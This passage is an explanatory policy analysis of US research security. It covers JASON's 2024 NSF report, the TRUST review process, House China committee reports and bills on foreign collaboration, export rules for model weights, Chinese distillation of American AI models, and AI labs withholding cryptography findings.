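JASON examined the matrix of critical technologies that the Department of Energy has kept for its national laboratories since 2018, which includes topics in AI, quantum science and batteries. Experts sort the research into green, yellow and red categories and revise them at least once a year. JASON found that this took a great deal of work and was feasible mainly because the laboratories already had large security staffs, which the NSF lacks.

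The categories were also ambiguous. JASON noted that researchers could describe some projects as either robotics or AI, and that the department's guidelines would impose additional controls under only one of those descriptions, though JASON did not say which. It added that both fields probably contain many projects that pose no security risk. This is a more concrete version of its 2019 objection to drawing a boundary around AI, because the guidelines had already drawn one and rewording a project's description could change which controls applied.

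Under JASON's alternative, the researcher would first say in the grant application whether the work might affect national security. In most cases, a sentence or two explaining why it would not should be enough. If the work might be sensitive, the researcher would describe its intended use, its technical maturity at the start and end of the grant, and any features that went beyond the open literature in ways that mattered for security. An NSF programme officer would check every answer before the usual scientific review. JASON admitted that the NSF did not yet have enough security expertise to do this across all its programmes.

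### Sensitive and highly sensitive research

JASON called research "sensitive" if it could feasibly develop to have a direct and predictable effect on national security. It called research "highly sensitive" if releasing information about it could already be shown to have a significant, direct and predictable effect. It expected only a small share of NSF-funded research to be sensitive, and an even smaller share to be highly sensitive.

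The consequences rise in steps:

1. Most research needs no action.
2. Sensitive research needs mitigations, such as a change in the project's scope, extra training, more frequent reports or better computer security.
3. Highly sensitive research needs controls. The NSF might exclude certain people, or require approval before researchers give a talk, publish a paper or post code and data.
4. CUI rules are a stricter form of control, with requirements for rooms, printers and computer systems.
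5. Classification is the strictest.

The fundamental research exemption survives the second step and ends at the third, where the group's unpublished technology comes under the export rules.

JASON should have distinguished sensitive from highly sensitive research more consistently. Its formal definitions use "significant, direct, and predictable" only for highly sensitive work, but elsewhere the report applies the same phrase to sensitive research. An NSF officer reading the report could reasonably be unsure which test determines whether a project loses its exemption.

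In 2019 JASON had preferred classification to any intermediate category, but in 2024 it accepted restrictions short of classification for a few projects and compared the problem to Corson's "gray area". It still thought controlled unclassified information (CUI) "a rather blunt and ineffective tool". For instance, the basic CUI rules allow information to go to foreign organisations.

JASON, which said it had no legal expertise, was unsure whether the NSF could apply CUI rules to discoveries not yet made. Those rules bind a university only through a contract, and they mostly concern information the government already has. Researchers on NSF grants produce new information and generally keep the rights to it. JASON preferred to put any restrictions in the terms of individual awards, which the NSF could change as a project developed.

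Such terms are hard to reconcile with NSDD-189, which allows restrictions on unclassified work only under a statute. JASON said the directive's principles remained valid and argued that research under controls is no longer fundamental research, but by that reasoning any agency could escape the directive by imposing a restriction. The NSF's founding law may be a better answer, since it allows the foundation to set security requirements, including limits on access to information. JASON cited this law as a possible basis for new rules but did not discuss whether it satisfied the directive's exception for statutes.

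Controls are also expensive. JASON used figures from the University of Oklahoma to estimate that security might roughly double the cost of a research programme with a budget of $1–3 million a year. The estimate relies on a single university, and it probably overstates the cost of milder controls because it includes an office building secure enough for classified work. JASON also reported that some universities had said they would refuse grants with CUI conditions, which would leave fewer American groups working on the subjects that mattered most to defence.

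### Technical maturity and the American lead

To judge whether a project's effect on security is predictable, JASON recommended technology readiness levels, a scale engineers use to describe how close an idea is to a working product. At level 1 researchers explore basic principles, at level 2 they propose applications, and at levels 3 and 4 they test whether these are feasible. JASON thought military importance can usually be demonstrated only around levels 5 and 6, when people test the technology in more realistic conditions.

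The 2024 JASON report's best example was the invisibility cloak. Physicists had proposed using specially structured materials to bend light around an object, and a working cloak would have had obvious military uses. Large cloaks proved unfeasible, but the software and manufacturing methods from that research helped engineers make better antennas for 5G phones. If the government had classified the research at the start, it would have delayed those antennas without protecting any working military technology.

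A high readiness level does not justify controls unless the technology also suits a military purpose. A very precise clock, for example, may be of little military use if it is too large or needs too much power. The NSF should also consider civilian benefits, since a better system for detecting foreign weapons tests might also help people prepare for earthquakes. JASON acknowledged that in rare cases even very early research might need protection.

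The last consideration is how far ahead the United States is. JASON thought that where the country is behind, cooperation may help it catch up. Where the race is close, restrictions may slow American researchers more than their rivals. Controls make most sense where the country has a definite lead and can accept slower progress.

JASON did not apply this advice to AI. One objection to the advice is that a leaked result may matter most in a close race, because it could be enough to put a rival ahead. JASON would presumably reply, as it says elsewhere in the report, that a determined rival will get the information anyway. This reply is more plausible for a short algorithm than for a large body of unpublished engineering knowledge.

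### Two AI projects under the test

Suppose a mathematician applies for a grant to study why very large neural networks make accurate predictions about data they were not trained on. She plans to publish her proofs and has no application in mind. The work would start at level 1 and probably stay there. A better theory might eventually help someone build a weapon, but nobody can trace a direct and predictable path to that result. She explains this in two sentences, the programme officer agrees, and the project keeps its exemption.

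An engineering group applies for money to develop software that finds armoured vehicles in drone video and ranks them as targets. The software already works on recorded footage, and the group wants to test it in flight on a small processor. The project might move from level 4 to level 6, and its military effect would be direct and predictable.

The NSF would then ask whether the software was good enough to be useful in combat and whether other countries already had something similar. If they did, controls would burden the group with little security benefit. If the United States was clearly ahead, the NSF could require approval before the group published its results or posted its code, and the exemption would end. It could also decline to fund the project or refer the group to the Defense Department, which JASON thought might sometimes be the most prudent course.

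Much academic AI research is harder to classify than either project. A method that lets image-recognition software run on small processors is useful in phones, hospital equipment and drones, and its readiness level depends on which use the reviewer considers. JASON's test would probably leave such a method unrestricted, because its military effect is indirect. Defenders of openness would agree with that result because general methods bring the widest benefits, but a critic could answer that these are also the methods China would most like to have.

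### Whether the readiness scale suits AI

JASON assumed that ideas take time and money to become technologies. An organisation that reads about early research must still invest heavily before it has anything useful, which JASON called a "natural barrier". JASON therefore thought that reviewing projects every three to five years, roughly the length of an NSF grant, was a good starting point.

In AI the barrier can be much lower. In May 2023, researchers at Stanford posted Direct Preference Optimization, a simpler way to train language models on human preferences. By October, Hugging Face had used it to train its Zephyr model. A method can thus go from a paper to a working system well within a single grant, and be in wide use by the time a reviewer returns after three years.

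The JASON report lists the shrinking distance between academic research and its applications among the main changes since the 1980s. It gives AI and large language models as examples of technology that now flows from commercial companies to the military. Companies do much of that work without NSF money, so a test for NSF grants would not cover it.

Still, the readiness scale has some use for AI. Few organisations can afford the computing power to train the largest models, and a military system must be tested and integrated with other equipment however quickly its algorithm spreads. The scale works reasonably well for a targeting system but badly for a general training method. More frequent reviews would help only with unpublished work, because changing the terms of a grant cannot make a published paper secret again.

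### The TRUST process

NSF released JASON's report in March 2024 and said it would have new review processes ready by a 24 May deadline. On 5 June it announced its framework in *Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST)* (2024). NSF staff would check researchers' current appointments and support, then look for anything they had failed to disclose. A team of five or six people, mostly from NSF, would also consider whether the project raised "potential foreseeable national security concerns". If it did, NSF would work with the university to reduce the risk, with the stated aim of finding "ways to get to 'yes'".

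The NSF adopted JASON's main idea of judging projects one at a time but changed the details. JASON wanted the security check before scientific review, whereas the NSF planned to do it afterwards. The NSF will therefore have fewer proposals to check, but some researchers will learn of a security problem only after their project has passed scientific review. The NSF's announcement does not mention readiness levels or distinguish sensitive from highly sensitive research, and "potential foreseeable" concerns seem easier to find than "direct and predictable" effects. It also doesn't specify what the NSF might require of a risky project, so a university can't tell from it whether a TRUST review could lead to a restriction that would end the project's exemption.

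The NSF chose quantum research for a TRUST pilot beginning in fiscal 2025. It planned to extend the process to the Act's other key technology areas in a second phase and to cover all of them in a third. AI is one of those areas, but it is unclear whether TRUST now covers it. In February 2026 AAU still described a process that would begin with quantum proposals and mentioned no extension. Stony Brook University's undated *National Science Foundation (NSF) Research Security Guidance* refers more broadly to "critical and emerging technologies" without naming the fields under review.

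Since 2024, the NSF's general rules for applicants have allowed it to return a proposal in any field, including AI, without scientific review if it has credible information of a national security concern. The NSF said it expected to do this rarely.

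## 2025–2026: new limits on research partners and AI models

JASON and the NSF wanted to judge research one project at a time, but the House Select Committee on China, set up in 2023, wanted Congress to rule out whole groups of Chinese partners. Between September 2024 and December 2025, the committee set out the critics' case in detail in several reports on American research with Chinese institutions.

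### What the committee counted

For *CCP on the Quad* (2024), the Republican staff of the select committee and the House education committee found 8,829 papers from the previous decade that acknowledged Defense Department money and had an author at a Chinese institution. About 8% of these (695) were on AI and autonomy, compared with 2,194 on advanced materials. The yearly total had fallen since 2018, but the staff still expected more than 500 papers in 2024.

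The House Select Committee on China then made two shorter searches. *Fox in the Henhouse*, published in September 2025, covered the Defense Department again. *Containment Breach*, published that December, covered the Department of Energy, which runs 17 national laboratories. The December report names AI and machine learning among the sensitive fields involved.

| Report | Source of funds | Period | Papers with Chinese partners | Papers with China's "defense research and industrial base" |
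|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CCP on the Quad* | Defense Department | 2014–2024 | 8,829 | More than 2,000 |
| *Fox in the Henhouse* | Defense Department | June 2023–June 2025 | About 1,400 | More than half |
| *Containment Breach* | Department of Energy | June 2023–June 2025 | About 4,350 | About 2,200 |

The last column needs careful reading because the committee's "defense research and industrial base" covers more than the Chinese army's own universities and the state weapons companies. It also includes about 60 universities that a state defence agency helps to supervise, among them Tsinghua and Peking, two of the country's most prestigious. Only a little over 150 of the Energy Department papers involved the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities whose main mission is military research. The committee's $6 billion figure for the Energy Department papers is also hard to interpret,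 because it includes contracts for running entire national laboratories.

The staff inferred harm from these papers but did not measure it. They found work on explosives, radar detection and coordinated drones in a small sample of the defence-funded papers, and concluded that such research had "likely been used to enable and strengthen" the Chinese army. A joint paper shows that two groups worked together, but not which of them learned more. *Containment Breach* complains, fairly, that nobody has studied whether American researchers gain as much from these partnerships as they give. That gap also weakens the committee's own conclusion. After calling for new legislation, the committee made a damage assessment its first recommendation to the Energy Department, which would provide the missing evidence.

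### The argument about know-how

The committee's better argument does not depend on the number of papers. It accepts that the results of fundamental research will be public, but says that partners also get raw data, unpublished findings, laboratory practice and the chance to question leading experts. The Corson panel had the same worry about foreign visitors learning through apprenticeship, and the committee extends it to co-authors abroad.

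Tianjin University is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so an American company needs a licence to send it certain technology. The staff also called it inconsistent that an American professor can develop more advanced technology with the same university under the fundamental research exemption.

The AI case study in *CCP on the Quad* concerns an unnamed professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who received at least $30 million in federal grants over three decades. Some of his Pentagon-funded work was on robots for intelligence and surveillance. During those years he joined several Chinese talent programmes and advised the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In 2020 he moved to China, where he founded a state-backed institute to build artificial general intelligence. The institute has recruited more than 30 scientists trained at leading American and British universities,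 many of them from his UCLA centre. The staff found at least seven recent papers by its researchers that American defence agencies helped fund.

This case is stronger evidence than the paper counts because it follows specific expertise from one country to the other. But the expertise moved with a researcher and his team, and withholding his papers would not have kept them in Los Angeles. It is also only one career, while thousands of Chinese doctoral graduates stay in the United States.

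In 2024 the staff still thought NSDD-189 "appropriate" for most fields. They proposed barring federally funded researchers from any collaboration with the Chinese army and the universities closest to it, and from collaboration with the wider defence base on critical or emerging technologies. The second ban would have stopped an American with a federal AI grant from working on AI with a colleague at Tsinghua. The staff wanted both bans to continue after the grant ended, for work on the same subject. By December 2025 the committee had dropped the distinction between fields and recommended that the Energy Department prohibit all research with the wider defence base.

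The staff described NSDD-189 as leaving collaboration unrestricted except when it involves classified information. They overlooked the directive's exception for statutes, which helps their side. If Congress bans certain research partners, an agency can enforce the ban without violating the directive.

### The universities' reply

The presidents of AAU and APLU answered in a joint letter to the armed services committees in October 2025. They argued that working with Chinese scientists shows Americans where China is already ahead, and that ending the partnerships "foists a blindfold on the United States". They added that someone may be named on a paper only to credit a dataset or a model. They also quoted the Pentagon's own guidance, updated that August: the benefits of open research "greatly outweigh any security benefit achieved by placing controls on fundamental research".

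The letter asserts that existing safeguards "are working" but gives no figures. The committee called the same safeguards "largely performative" in *Containment Breach*, because researchers report on themselves and agencies rarely check. Its example was the University of Maryland, which paid $500,000 in 2024 to settle allegations that it had not disclosed foreign support. In correspondence the committee obtained, a professor there told Huawei that its money might be easier to approve as a gift than as a contract. The case is a bad one, but a single example cannot show how common the problem is.

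China rejected the findings. An embassy spokesman said the committee "has no credibility to speak of", Klepper and Tang reported for the Associated Press.

### The SAFE Research Act

The universities' letter was aimed at a bill by the select committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican. The House had added his SAFE Research Act to its version of the annual defence act. Zhang (2025), in *House Proposes Banning Federal Funds for Researchers with ‘Hostile’ Foreign Ties*, describes the main provisions:

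- Researchers affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity" could not receive federal grants, and would remain ineligible for five years after ending the connection, unless they ended it within 90 days of the bill's passage.
- Applicants would disclose five years of collaborations, gifts and travel involving China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.
- The Defense Department could not fund universities that partnered with hostile entities on government lists.
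- Agency heads could grant waivers case by case.

AAU and APLU objected most to the definitions. They read the bill as covering any agreement with any university in China, including language courses and study abroad, as well as work with former students who had gone home. A scientist could lose funding over a paper published years earlier, when the collaboration was lawful. The committee described its target more narrowly, as entities under an adversary's control that pose a national security risk.

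Others joined the opposition. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said the ban on teaching relationships contradicted exemptions in the CHIPS and Science Act. The Asian American Scholar Forum expected the burden to fall mainly on scientists of Chinese descent. STM and AAP (2025), which represent scholarly publishers, warned of damage to "the transparent exchange of knowledge".

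President Trump signed the defence act without the SAFE Research Act on 18 December 2025, the day after the committee released *Containment Breach* with the bill attached. APLU's *Washington Update* credited the associations' lobbying for the omission. The lobbying may well have helped, but the Senate's version of the defence act had never contained the measure, and the House had passed its version on party lines.

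The associations supported some restrictions. In a second letter on the same defence act, AAU and APLU backed extending a ban on Pentagon money for any fundamental research project in which a researcher has current or pending support from an institution on the department's "1286 list" of problematic foreign entities. They liked this rule because officials could apply it project by project. They opposed a Senate proposal to cut off defence funds to universities with any contract with a country or entity of concern, which would have covered history programmes and the sharing of earthquake data. They also opposed making universities certify where former employees had gone to work, and suggested an exit briefing instead.

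By late 2025, both sides accepted that some Chinese institutions should be off limits for some federally funded research. They disagreed about how many institutions to list and whether the list should cover co-authors as well as funders.

### Bans by name in 2026

In May 2026 Moolenaar proposed a simpler bill, the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries (SIRA) Act, announced in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer Funded Research From China* (2026). The bill would prohibit spending federal research money on collaborations with entities on US restricted lists. The Pentagon had already tightened its own policy, and Moolenaar said in *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* that his bill "simply codifies" that change and extends it to the whole government. The law firm Choate warned in *Proposed SIRA Act May Signal Expanded Restrictions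 on Foreign Research Collaborations* (2026) that the bill's definition of "research collaboration" includes routine activities.

He said this at a hearing on 15 July, where he pressed the science agencies to adopt one policy. According to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 20, 2026* (2026), officials from the Energy Department and the National Institutes of Health said they were considering bans but still assessed risks case by case. Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out that the NSF's research security office had shrunk from ten people to five since the end of 2024. If the five include its chief, that is the smallest staff the CHIPS and Science Act allows.

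A few days earlier, the NSF had announced its own ban on funding research with entities that the Pentagon and other agencies have flagged, including Huawei and some Chinese universities. It planned to apply the ban in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026.

This is a large change from what JASON recommended. Suppose the mathematician who studies why neural networks work wants to write a proof with a colleague at a listed university. JASON's test would not restrict her project, but under the NSF's ban she could not use her grant for the collaboration. She could still publish the proof by herself, and her colleague could read it the same day. The ban limits the exchange of know-how, which is the committee's stronger concern, but does not restrict published results.

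A university could also argue that a ban on partners conflicts with NSDD-189 because it restricts the conduct of research without a statute. Moolenaar's bill would settle the matter by providing that statute. The House version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), went to the Science Committee on 19 May. By June, the Senate version had no co-sponsors and had not moved beyond its introduction, according to AIP's *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act of 2026* (2026). Either version will lapse if Congress has not passed it when its term ends on 3 January 2027.

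In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version of the annual defence bill that would make the Pentagon's research security programme permanent. According to AAU, the bill would also require a chief research security officer at every university that receives more than $50 million a year in federal research money. Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July over other issues, including its cost and the war with Iran.

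Meanwhile the administration acted without Congress. In August the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to investigate their financial and research ties with China, Russia and Iran by the end of the month or risk losing federal funds, according to AIP's *The Week of Aug 24, 2026* (2026). The same month, the White House published a national security science strategy, which calls for tighter limits on passing know-how to China and lists AI first among its examples. The strategy also calls for attracting the world's best researchers, which will be harder if they expect trouble over their former colleagues.

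University associations told Commerce in 2020 that lists of names are easier to follow than lists of technologies. In September 2025, however, Commerce extended its export restrictions to unlisted affiliates of certain listed entities. COGR, AAU and APLU (2025) complained that universities would now have to trace who owned each foreign partner. They expected many universities to drop legitimate collaborations because they could not be sure of a partner's ownership. In November, Commerce suspended the rule for a year.

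### Export controls on model weights

The January 2025 export rule on model weights required a licence only for closed models that were above a threshold of computing power and at least as powerful as the best open model.

Leaving out open weights follows the same reasoning as the exemption for published research, since a licence is pointless for something anyone can download. But it meant that a company needed permission to send its weights to one Chinese customer and none to release them to the whole world. Each stronger open model would also have freed some closed ones from control. Few university groups could afford to train a model above the threshold, so the rule would mainly have affected companies.

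The Commerce Department gave up enforcing the rule in May 2025, but even if enforced, it would have covered only the export of a model's weights. A foreign company can learn a good deal from a model without the weights by sending it questions and collecting the answers.

### How China gains from American AI

The Corson panel ranked open science below purchases, espionage and illegal trade as a way for technology to reach the Soviet Union. For AI in 2026, the comparison also has to include distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

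On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use to build competing models. An unnamed US official quoted by Reuters said the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several (Reuters, 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*).

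If the official is right, the most important channel is commercial products, and restrictions on university research would not affect it. That would be close to Corson's finding. But the claim comes from one anonymous official, and the people closer to the developers made weaker claims. Distillation also requires engineers who already know how to train large models. Some of their knowledge comes from open papers and some from years in American laboratories, and investigators cannot measure either contribution.

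The House reports and the advisory may both be right, because they concern different things. The committee looked mainly for military benefits from academic work and counted joint papers, while the agencies looked mainly for commercial copying of finished models and named companies. Their evidence therefore cannot be added up or ranked. The best-documented academic case in AI, that of the UCLA professor, concerns the movement of people. There is no comparable evidence of harm from the ordinary reading of open papers, which is what a publication control would stop, though reading is also the hardest channel to observe.

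### The withheld cryptography findings

In December 2026 a publication question arose that Reagan's directive does not cover. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

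According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team in contact with the agency. The joint statement announced no pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against the use of their models to develop new attacks.

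NSDD-189 has no bearing on either decision. The passages that Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) quotes apply to "federally-funded" fundamental research, and these companies were doing their own work. If a university group had made the same discovery on an unclassified federal grant, the funding agency could not have ordered the group to withhold it from publication without classifying the work or relying on a statute.

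In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. She wrote that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Her point resembles the Corson panel's fourth test, which allowed restrictions only where the United States controlled the technology, alone or with equally careful allies. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her argument because a third could do the same.

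There is still good reason to withhold the methods for a while, because users of the weak algorithms can use the time to move to the newer standards. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027. The delay helps if people do move, but it helps less as others come closer to finding the same weaknesses.
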